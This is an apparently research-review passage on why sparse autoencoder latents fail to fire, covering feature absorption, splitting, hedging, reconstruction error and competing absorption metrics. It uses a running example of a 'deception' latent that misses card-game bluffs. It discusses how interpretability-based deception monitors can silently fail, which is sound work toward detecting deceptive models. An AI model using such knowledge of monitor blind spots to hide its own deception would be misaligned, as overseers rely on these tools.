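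Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent that fires on every dog and a "labrador" latent that fires on every labrador and nothing else. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its $r$ is always $-1$ there. Because the range is a single point, the condition requires $\cos\theta = 1$. The two latents would then have to write the same direction, making one of them redundant. At any other angle, some small change to the latents' activities lowers the loss.

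The $\delta$ proof describes such a change. Since "dog" is active on every labrador, training can slightly reduce its activity there without pushing it below zero, and the "labrador" decoder can supply the difference. Nothing stops this process until "dog" reaches zero on some labradors.

Now suppose "dog" never fires on labradors. If labradors appear in one input out of 100, always at the same strength, then $r$ for "labrador" is 99 when it fires and $-1$ when it doesn't. Both values occur while "dog" is off. Since $-\cos\theta$ is always between $-1$ and 1, it falls within the range from $-1$ to 99 at any angle, and the pair passes.

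Even if the network represented every labrador as a dog, the dictionary's "dog" latent would still not fire on labradors. It would also not fire if the network represented labradors as something else entirely. The latent's failure to fire is therefore no evidence either way about whether the network represents labradors as dogs.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On about 65,000 tokens from the training dataset, he checked some 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 most active latents and found no violations. The absence of even one strictly nested pair is striking because language is full of hierarchies. But the test is easy to pass, since a single token on which the child fires and the parent doesn't can be enough. A slightly unreliable parent latent would therefore also pass.

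The violations appeared on text unlike the SAE's training data. One latent responds to foreign words in English prose. On French Wikipedia it fired almost everywhere, including every time a latent for words like "as" and "like" fired, so it became that latent's parent. In the English training data, the grammatical latents had fired almost entirely without their new parents. One of them fired 2,129 times, 2,115 of them without its new parent. The condition therefore applies to an SAE on data similar to its training data. A researcher who runs an SAE trained on web text over transcripts of a deception game can't rely on the condition to predict which latents will fire together.

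Dorrell states other limits of his result. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them and still not be optimal. He derived them, like his result on endless splitting, for plain dictionary learning, which leaves out the encoder. He also tested only some sets of more than two latents. The $\delta$ proof does include a real encoder, but only for two features in an idealized setting. Together, the two results give fairly strong support to the claim that sparsity and hierarchy are enough to produce absorption, but much weaker support to any claim about how often it happens in a given language model.

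### Absorption as a form of splitting

Chanin and colleagues define absorption as a problematic form of feature splitting. In Dorrell's more precise account, splitting replaces a general latent with latents for mutually exclusive subtypes, which satisfy his condition easily. Absorption does the same, except that one category is "none of the other subtypes", which the general latent now represents.

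A fully absorbing latent has the decoder direction $f_1 + f_2$, the parent plus the child. The dedicated latent in feature splitting has the same direction, and using it incurs a lower sparsity penalty than pairing a general latent with a specific one. The only difference is that in absorption the general latent remains, to cover inputs that contain the parent but no subtype with its own latent.

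The invented collection from earlier has 1,000 deceptive passages: 450 about fraud, 350 about broken promises, 150 about bluffing and 50 about other things. Assume that the model represents the general concept of deception in every passage, and that any latent for a specific subtype completely absorbs the general direction.

| Subtypes with their own latents | Passages on which the general latent fires | Recall |
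|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| Bluffing | 850 | 85% |
| Bluffing, broken promises | 500 | 50% |
| Bluffing, broken promises, fraud | 50 | 5% |

Most people would call the second row absorption and the last row splitting with a few cases left over, but any line between them is arbitrary. The second row is probably more dangerous, because a latent with 85% recall looks like a good deception detector.

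*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. Splitting then means that a broad latent's set is roughly the union of several narrower sets that hardly overlap. Absorption means that the parent's latent fails to fire on some part of the child concept. By these definitions, the last row of the table is both splitting and absorption. The definition of absorption is also too broad for diagnosing why a latent fails to fire. It doesn't require another latent to have taken over the parent's direction, so a general latent that missed some bluffs because of noise would count as absorbed.

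Some papers use "absorption" to mean nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues meant. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says that absorption occurs when children such as "apple" and "banana" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction and lose their separate latents. The general latent survives in that case, so "fruit" would fire on an apple. A researcher who cites absorption to explain a silent general latent therefore needs Chanin and colleagues' definition.

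(Something like this reverse process can happen in the same dictionary. If an SAE has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the labrador direction into "dog", even if the two directions are at right angles. A general latent can therefore lose the subtypes that have their own latents while tilting toward those that don't.)

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because of how the latents are labeled. When "starts with L" splits into a lowercase and an uppercase latent, both labels include the letter, so a search for one will probably find the other. An absorbing latent is usually labeled only for its specific concept. If a latent that fires on bluffs in card games has absorbed the general deception direction, an automatic labeler may well call it "poker". Someone who searches the dictionary for "deception" will then miss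 this latent and find the general one, which did not fire on the bluff.

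## Absorption measured in language models

Chanin and colleagues knew which features were present in their toy data because they had put them there. For a real language model, they needed a concept they could check without relying on the SAE, so they chose the first letter of a word. The word's spelling shows whether the concept applies, and a linear probe can detect the first letter in the activations.

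### The word "short"

The prompts give Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, such as "dog" in "mirth has the first letter: M dog has the first letter:". The team reads the activation vector at the new word and scores the model's answer using *logits*, the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The score is the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. When the team inserts an SAE into the model, it adds the reconstruction error back in, so the output stays the same until the team ablates a latent.

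In the clearest case, latent 6510 of a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a series of such words, it fired on every one except "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe finds the S in the word's activation vector. Latent 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", and nothing about those examples suggests a connection with first letters.

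The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires, presumably on other S words, since latent 6510 does not fire on "short". These differences roughly cancel, so latent 1085 adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, the main latent, normally would.

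Chanin and colleagues then ablated each active latent in turn. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the measure by more than 6, while no other latent lowered it by close to 0.5. Later layers could have been using latent 1085 to identify the word and working out the letter from that, so the team removed the probe direction from latent 1085's output and ablated only the remainder. The large effect disappeared, which showed that the model was getting the letter from the small part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction.

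For this one word, the evidence of absorption is about as complete as it could be. The concept was present and in use, the concept's own latent did not fire, and the team identified the latent that had taken over its role.

Absorption is also harder to spot in this case than in the toy models. There, the parent and child directions are equally long, so a fully absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent. Here the similarity is 0.12, so the part along the parent's direction is only about an eighth as long as the rest. With an L1 penalty, merging two parts this unequal would reduce their combined activity by about 10%, compared with 30% for equal parts. But Gemma Scope's training penalizes the number of latents that fire, so dropping the general latent reduces the count by one however short the part along the parent's direction is.

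Absorption may also explain an uneven result from the same study. The team tried to change the letter that Gemma reports by setting the main latent for the true letter to zero and switching on the main latent for another letter. This often worked in layers 7 to 9, but the averages combined words where the edit worked completely with words where it had no effect. The edit should work less well on absorbed words, because their main latent is already at zero, but the team did not check whether the words it failed on were the absorbed ones.

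### The absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter on 80% of the tokens and keep the rest for testing.
2. Use k-sparse probes to find the letter's main latents, including any pieces into which it has split.
3. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
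4. On each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of every latent, using an approximation called integrated gradients.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

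Step 2 keeps ordinary splitting out of the count. If one latent covers "l" and another covers "L", both are main latents, and a token counts as missed only when neither fires.

The absorption rate counts only the misses that pass step 5, so it can be much lower than the share of tokens the main latents miss. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens and the main latents miss 240 of them. If 50 of a sample of 200 misses pass step 5, the estimate is 60 absorbed tokens, a rate of 6%, although the main latents' recall on these tokens is only 76%. The other 180 misses either have another cause or are cases of absorption that the test is too strict to detect.

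Of the two thresholds in step 5, the one on the ablation lead matters much more. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. Roughly one in nine unrelated latents would therefore exceed the 0.025 cosine threshold by chance. Chanin and colleagues use the cosine only as a quick filter, and note that most of the absorbing latents they found scored between 0.05 and 0.15. They chose the ablation threshold of 1.0 after inspecting cases by hand, and think that anything from 0.5 to 3.0 would do as well. In the "short" case the lead was more than 5.

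The team thinks this rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out partial absorption, because a main latent that fires even faintly does not count as silent. It also leaves out cases in which two or more latents share the parent's direction, because the strongest may not lead the others by enough.

Because the metric relies on ablation, it works only for layers 0 to 17 in Gemma 2 2B. By later layers, the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in those layers. The metric also requires a task that the model can answer with a single token, which is much harder to design for something like deception than for spelling.

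### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. These also included SAEs they trained themselves on the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, using both L1 and TopK training. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern by layer but varied widely between letters.

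They present the rates as curves. A blog post by Jakub Dvořák (2026), *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, gives figures but has not been peer reviewed. On SAEs with about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, he found a mean first-letter absorption rate of 3.2%. The rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. The rate for last letters followed a similar curve.

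Absorption affected about one token in eight in the sparsest of these SAEs and about one in a hundred in the densest. These rates are averages over letters, so a researcher with a silent "deception" latent can't take a figure such as 3% or 13% as the chance that absorption has silenced it. Even the L0 at which a latent works best differs between letters. Chanin and colleagues got the highest F1 at the lowest L0 for rare letters like "z", and at an L0 of around 30 to 50 for others.

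### Replacing ablation with projection

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) dropped the ablation step in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs. They wanted a metric that works at every layer, and they had found by manual inspection that the original metric missed many cases. In some SAEs, most of the absorption they saw was partial or involved several absorbing latents.

Their version asks how much of the probe direction each latent writes. If latent $i$ fires with strength $f_i$ and has a decoder direction $d_i$ of length 1, its contribution along the unit probe direction $p$ is

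$$c_i = f_i \,(d_i \cdot p)$$

Let $C_{main}$ be the sum of the main latents' contributions and $C_{abs}$ the sum for the latents that count as absorbing. A token gets a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly and $C_{main}$ is smaller than $a \cdot p$, the amount of the probe direction in the original activation vector. The absorbing latents must also supply at least a set share of $a \cdot p$. The score is then

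$$\frac{C_{abs}}{C_{abs} + C_{main}}$$

and the SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The score would be 1 on "short", where the main latent contributes nothing. In the toy example of partial absorption, the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child's latent supplied about 0.78, so the score would be 0.78. The ablation metric would be zero in that case.

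The extra sensitivity can also make the score high when no absorption has taken place. Under the default settings listed by Karvonen and colleagues, any latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small its cosine similarity with the probe, and there is no limit on how many can count. Negative contributions don't enter the score. Suppose a main latent works properly and contributes 0.60, and 40 unrelated latents also fire, of which 21 contribute 0.02 each by chance and 19 contribute −0.02 each. If the reconstruction is exact, $a \cdot p$ is 0.64, of which the main latent supplies 94%. But $C_{abs}$ is 0.42, so the score is 0.42 / 1.02, or about 41%.

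Later papers use stricter settings, but the settings differ between papers. *AbsTopK* (2025) requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 and a 40% share of the projection, and attributes these values to SAEBench. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 0.1 and 40% for its main score and allows at most three absorbing latents. It adds a score for "full" absorption, which requires that the main latents do not fire and that a single latent supplies the 40%.

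| Settings | Minimum cosine with the probe | Minimum share of the projection | Score in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues' defaults | none | none | 41% |
| *AbsTopK* | 0.025 | 40% | 0 |
| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, main score | 0.1 | 40% | 0 |

An absorption score from one paper therefore means little next to a score from another, unless both give their settings.

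Within a single benchmark the comparisons are more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and concentrated on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They plot one minus the absorption score, so that higher is better, and the plots show these patterns:

- **Design:** The standard SAE with an L1 penalty had more absorption than any other design. A nested design called Matryoshka, which researchers developed partly with this problem in mind, had the least.
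- **Width:** Absorption increased with dictionary size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Gemma Scope's SAEs followed the same trend up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B.
- **L0:** Absorption decreased as more latents fired per token.

The last pattern is some evidence that chance contributions do not dominate the score at the default settings. If they did, the score would probably rise with L0, because more unrelated latents would be firing. Chance may still inflate the scores overall, but it does not seem to produce the trend.

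The width trend is less certain. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens, so each latent in the larger dictionaries probably had less data, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction. The patterns also differed substantially on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. The team attributes this to such a small model representing spelling too weakly for the test to work.

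In the same experiments, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe automatically. If the trend toward more absorption in wider SAEs is real, a researcher who picks an SAE for those qualities will tend to get one with more of it, and a latent's failure to fire will be weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

### Whether the projection score over-reports

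Dvořák ran both kinds of metric on a property other than spelling, whether a word begins with a capital letter. His projection test, which checks for a single latent that clearly dominates the others, flagged 12% of 130 candidate tokens, against 3% when he replaced the probe with a random direction. The ablation test flagged none of 727 candidates on Gemma 2 2B and none of 273 on Gemma 2 9B. He concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption for this property.

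He tested several mundane explanations for the zero absorption rate. Gemma 2 9B answers the capitalization question correctly 91% of the time, so the model can do the task. At the same layer and L0, the ablation metric detected absorption in spelling at a rate of 4.5%. When he made the spelling task harder, lowering the model's accuracy to about 90%, the metric still found absorption in roughly 2% to 3.5% of cases.

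The projection result is based on about 16 tokens, and the 95% confidence intervals for the real and random directions overlap slightly (7.7% to 19.1%, and 1.4% to 8.1%). The two metrics also have different numbers of candidates, so they may not have judged the same tokens. Dvořák acknowledges that capitalization was the only structural property with enough data, and that he used one family of models and one type of SAE. His test is also stricter than the SAEBench defaults, which do not require a dominant latent. His result is therefore evidence about projection in general, not about the scores that Karvonen and colleagues published.

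A larger problem is that "over-report" is the right word only if the ablation metric is correct. Chanin and colleagues designed their metric to be conservative, and they chose the required lead of 1.0 by looking at spelling prompts. A question about capitals might produce smaller logit differences. The ablation metric also depends on how well the model does the task. In Dvořák's spelling experiments, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy improved from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed at about 60% of candidates. The SAE was presumably the same throughout, so the change reflects the model's performance on the prompt.

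A test on data whose true features are known would be stronger evidence here, but none seems to exist yet. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's measures, partly on synthetic data with a known set of features. He left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality. This is unfortunate, since the synthetic data contain 128 trees of parent and child features in which a child can occur only with its parent, the structure that produces absorption.

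The audit weakens one piece of supporting evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in most SAE designs, setting a fixed number of latents to zero was less effective at removing an unwanted cue from a classifier when the SAE was wider. They suggested splitting or absorption as a cause. Chanin found that scores on this measure can get worse as an SAE trains, and can correlate negatively with true quality when many latents are set to zero. He recommends against using the measure to evaluate SAEs.

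For now, the two metrics are best used to answer different questions. Projection shows whether other latents write the concept's direction while the main latent is silent or weak, and ablation shows whether the model uses what one of them writes. Projection is therefore needed to tell whether a silent latent means that the concept is absent from the activations, and Dvořák's random-direction control is a sensible addition. Claiming that the hidden concept affected the model's behavior requires ablation as well.

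### From letters to families of concepts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns spelling, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the first-letter benchmark to families of concepts. *HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses "absorption" in the reverse sense, where a general direction replaces specific latents, as when a single "fruit" direction replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. It derives when this should happen.

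In its model, each child has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction, $r_i$ is particular to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how far the children differ from the parent. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, apart from the $u_i$ themselves. When $k$ children are active at once, the activation vector is

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

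where $S$ is the set of active children. The SAE pays $\lambda$ for each latent that fires. With a separate latent for each child, it rebuilds $x$ exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. With only a parent latent, it pays $\lambda$ once but loses everything particular to the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k$, or in other words when $\lambda$ is at least

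$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha^2$ is 0.25, the boundary is 0.50 for two active children and 0.31 for five, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. There is no boundary when only one child is active, as on a token that activates only "apple", because using one child latent is as sparse as using one parent latent and makes no error.

Here a stronger sparsity penalty removes the specific latents and keeps the general one, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' proof it stops the general one from firing whenever the child is present. The results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues allow the SAE to reconstruct its inputs less accurately and consider no inputs on which the parent occurs without any child. The earlier proof keeps the reconstruction exact and depends on such inputs.

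On synthetic data, the observed boundary was within 15% of the predicted one in all 30 settings. This check compared the losses of the same two strategies that define the boundary, so it mostly confirms the algebra. A harder test used trained TopK SAEs, which switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children.

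Zhang and colleagues' prediction failed its first test on a real model. They took 50 families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured how often the members of each family shared the same most active latent in an SAE trained on Pythia-160M. They had registered in advance a prediction that families with a higher boundary would share less, with a correlation of −0.6 or stronger, but the correlation was +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, because members of a small family are more likely to share a most active latent by chance.

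They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent's direction with how well they match the children's. They chose its details using the original families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. After controlling for family size, the correlation with the boundary was −0.605 across 75 new families at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 at layer 11. Randomly swapping family members did not reproduce these correlations.

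Freezing the measure before testing it on new families makes the result more credible than most repairs of a failed prediction. But the measure estimates the parent's direction differently at each of the two layers, and the study covers one small model. With family size held fixed, the estimated boundary also varies only with $\alpha^2$, so the correlation shows that a family whose members lie close together tends to have decoder directions nearer to the group than to its members, which one might expect without the theory.

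An intervention also failed to separate a parent such as "fruit" from a child such as "apple". When the team added a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6, the model's preference for the parent category rose by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect, so the family's shared region of activation space does affect the model's preference.

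None of these tests measures whether a general latent fails to fire on some members of its family. Zhang and colleagues state that their boundary predicts which directions the dictionary contains, and that the gaps Chanin and colleagues found are a separate matter.

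## Telling absorption, splitting and other causes apart

Four tests help to show why a labelled latent did not fire. A linear probe on the raw activations shows whether they contain the concept, and a k-sparse probe shows how many latents are needed to detect the concept. The decoder directions of the latents that did fire show which of them contributed to the concept's direction. Ablating those latents shows whether the model's output depends on them. As in the "short" experiment, it helps to ablate each latent twice, once completely and once keeping the part of its output along the probe direction.

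| Explanation | Linear probe on raw activations | k-sparse probe as k grows | Other latents that fire | Ablating those latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the concept | Does no better than its controls | Stays near chance | None writes a direction common to examples of the concept | No effect specific to the concept |
| Splitting | Succeeds | F1 jumps with each sibling latent | A sibling that covers a whole subtype and writes the concept's direction | Large effect along the probe direction, little elsewhere |
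| Absorption | Succeeds | F1 starts high and creeps up | A specific latent that also writes some of the concept's direction | Large effect along the probe direction, little elsewhere |
| The concept is in the reconstruction error | Succeeds | F1 levels off well below the probe's | None writes much of the direction | Little effect |
| The label is wrong | Succeeds | F1 is high without the labelled latent | A different latent that tracks the concept | Large effect from the different latent |
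| The input is unlike the SAE's training data | May succeed | Works on ordinary text but not on these inputs | Unusual combinations, with a larger error | Hard to interpret |
| A narrow SAE mixes correlated features (hedging) | Succeeds | F1 rises slowly | Several latents, each mixing the concept with others | Also affects the correlated concepts |
| Latents match no single feature (the diffuse phase) | Succeeds | F1 rises only with many latents | Many, each writing a little of the direction | No latent stands out |

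The rows for splitting and absorption match what Chanin and colleagues observed in spelling tasks. Most of the other rows are inferences from how each fault arises, so they are less certain.

The k-sparse probe separates the clear cases well. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would have classified "L" as split and "N" as not split.

The pattern of misses also helps tell splitting from absorption. Under splitting, the labelled latent fails to fire on a coherent subtype, such as every word with a capital L. Under absorption, the misses look scattered, because a different specific latent fires in place of the labelled one each time. If a deception latent fires on only one kind of deception, the concept has probably split, but if it fires on nearly every kind, with odd exceptions, absorption is more likely. For a hypothesis about the model's goals, this distinction matters less than whether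 the model represents the concept at all, which it does under both explanations.

### Controls for the probe

A probe for a concept should fail if the model does not represent that concept, but it can also succeed by picking up something else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. A probe on its activations for 300 film-review sentences still predicted better than chance whether the sentiment was positive. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and counting only results that exceed those from the copy. This applies to SAEs too, because SAEs trained on randomized networks still produce latents that look interpretable.

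*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduces another check, a control task that gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If accuracy is high but selectivity is low, the probe may have learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the activations. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them.

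A probe for deception also needs a text-only baseline classifier. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, the input to a deterministic model already fixes its activations, so a probe can't find information that the input lacked. The useful question is how the model organizes the information in the input. If the baseline detects lies as well as the probe does, the probe may just be relying on telltale words.

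A failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is absent either, because the probe tests only linear directions at one layer and token, and it may miss kinds of deception that its training examples left out.

### Concepts in the reconstruction error

A concept can be present in the activations and missing from every latent. If $e = a - \hat{a}$ is the reconstruction error, then for a probe direction $p$,

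$$a \cdot p = b_{dec} \cdot p + \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot p) + e \cdot p$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If most of the difference between deceptive and honest inputs is in the last term, the SAE has left the concept out. Neither splitting nor absorption can then explain the silence, since both require other latents to write the direction.

There is good evidence that SAE reconstruction error contains more than noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear function of the activation vector to predict the error. Across SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they could explain 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. They also checked that the function wasn't mainly correcting latents that fire too weakly. They conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn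 some large linear subspaces of the activations. If a concept's direction lay in such a subspace, a probe would find it easily, but it wouldn't show up in the latents.

A larger SAE won't necessarily help. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly have high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. They also split the error into a part that a linear function can predict and a nonlinear remainder. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the linear part did, and their latents were harder to interpret. This suggests that the missing features are mostly in the linear part.

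According to Dorrell, an optimal dictionary can leave a concept in the error if the concept's strength varies widely while each latent is off. A stronger sparsity penalty makes this easier. Deception can come up in text about almost any subject, so a dictionary may well be able to leave it out in this way.

### Wrong labels and unfamiliar text

A latent may also fail to fire because it never tracked the concept in its label. One latent that Dorrell examined fires on islands and beaches in web text, but inside nested indentation in computer code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites a similar result for BERT, where neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning had it only on a particular dataset.

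If the k-sparse probe gives the labelled latent little weight and detects the concept well without it, the label is probably wrong. Splitting can produce a similar result, but a latent for one subtype of deception still has high precision, whereas a mislabelled latent also fires on a lot of honest text.

The "islands" latent also shows how a label can fail when the text changes. Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents held on English Wikipedia but failed on French and German Wikipedia and on code. In code, a latent for stray spaces in prose fired on indentation in general, so it was always active when the "islands" latent was. The SAE's errors also changed. Some of the clearest problems involved latents that fire on formatting in web text but on whitespace in code, which suggests that the dictionary lacked latents for structure that matters in code.

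An SAE can leave a concept in its reconstruction error when it processes text unlike its training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs' errors were easier to predict linearly, so these SAEs had probably missed features that a dictionary could have represented.

Transcripts of a deception game may be just as unlike an SAE's training data. A sign of this mismatch is a change in the SAE's overall behavior, such as a larger error, a different L0 or many new nested pairs of latents. The comparison needs equal amounts of text, because a latent that fires only three times in a short transcript may look nested by chance.

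### Correlated features in a narrow autoencoder

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrow SAEs have a different problem, called *hedging*. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for two correlated features mixes them into one latent. This mixing comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a parent feature occurs alone on a share $p_{10}$ of inputs and with its child on a share $p_{11}$, and that the SAE has only one latent. Let its encoder and decoder share a single unit direction, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction toward the child's. The average squared error is

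$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent tracks only the parent, and a small tilt lowers the error. The minimum is at

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, as in the toy model of absorption, the best tilt is about 13 degrees. At that tilt, the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, and the error is 24% lower than with no tilt. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these probabilities, and the ratio of child to parent was about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

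This kind of mixing makes the latent fire more strongly when the child is present, so it doesn't explain why a latent fails to fire. But when the team made the second feature less likely in the presence of the first, hedging gave the latent a negative component of the second. A "deception" latent in a narrow SAE might similarly subtract features that rarely accompany deception in web text, and so fail to fire on a lie where one of them is strong. This is only an inference, because the team measured mixing and not missed inputs.

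Encoder and decoder directions help distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging tilts both in the same way, whereas absorption makes the parent's encoder subtract the child but leaves the parent's decoder unchanged. The team used this difference to measure hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. For Gemma, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Switching to a narrower SAE to avoid absorption may therefore cause a feature to fail to fire because of hedging instead.

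### Latents that match no single feature

All the explanations so far depend on latents at least roughly following features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a case where they mostly don't. Plascencia placed 256 artificial features in a 64-dimensional space, with up to about eight active at a time, and trained 200 SAEs with 256 or 512 latents. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. No SAE recovered all 256 features, and none had a latent that met the paper's definition of a merger of two features. Another 3,300 training runs with a more common optimizer gave the same result.

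The SAEs still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their codes were about 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and the latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. A label on such a latent would describe an accidental overlap with a concept, so we could infer very little from the latent's failure to fire.

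Making more of the features nested, which should have encouraged absorption, had almost no effect. But the nested features were also much rarer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

The diffuse phase probably doesn't explain most silent latents in language models. In the 200 main runs, between 23% and 48% of latents fired on an average input, whereas fewer than 300 out of a million or more did so in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The first-letter experiments also found latents that clearly lined up with a probe. Plascencia tested only plain SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic data, but his results do show that good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has learned the right latents.

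### The tests in order

A sensible order starts with the tests that could make the later ones pointless:

1. Compare the SAE's error, L0 and nested pairs on the inputs in question with those on ordinary text.
2. Train a linear probe on other examples of the concept and test it, with controls, on the inputs in question.
3. Work out how much of the probe direction comes from each latent and how much is in the reconstruction error.
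4. Run a k-sparse probe on a broad collection of examples.
5. Check what else activates the latents that write the direction, and compare encoders with decoders.
6. Ablate the strongest of these latents, completely and then sparing the probe direction.

In a hypothetical example, a dataset contains 1,000 lies, 40 of them bluffs in a card game, and 1,000 true statements, 40 of them honest remarks about the speaker's cards. (Real experiments rarely have such reliable labels for intent.) A latent labelled "deception" fires on 800 of the lies and 40 of the true statements, but on only 2 of the 40 bluffs.

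**Step 1.** The SAE leaves 21% of the variance unexplained on the card-game text and 20% on web text. L0 is also similar, at 62 and 60 respectively, and there are no extra nested pairs. Unfamiliar text is therefore an unlikely cause, although these averages can't rule out a problem with one particular latent.

In step 2, the researcher trains the probe only on statements unrelated to cards. The probe then classifies 72 of the 80 card-game statements correctly, including 34 of the 38 bluffs that the latent missed. A classifier that uses only the words gets 50 right, and a probe on a randomized copy of the model gets 47. The activations evidently contain something that distinguishes bluffs from honest remarks. It could be deception or something correlated with it, such as a mismatch between the statement and the cards.

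**Step 3.** On average, the activations for those 34 bluffs lie 5.0 units further along the probe direction than those for honest remarks about cards. The difference breaks down as follows:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Deception" latent | 0 |
| Latent labelled "poker" | 3.9 |
| All other latents | 0.6 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.5 |

Only 10% of the difference is in the error, so the SAE has not left the concept out. The researcher should repeat this step with random directions, as Dvořák did. Even a clear result doesn't show that later layers use the "poker" latent's output.

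**Step 4.** The "deception" latent comes first in the k-sparse ranking, with an F1 of 0.87, so its label seems right. Adding the "poker" latent raises F1 to 0.89, and no other latent adds more. This gain of 0.02 is below the usual threshold of 0.03, so the concept does not count as split. But the result depends on the mix of lies in the collection. If 100 of the 1,000 lies were bluffs, adding the "poker" latent would raise F1 by about 0.05 and count as a split, even with the same SAE.

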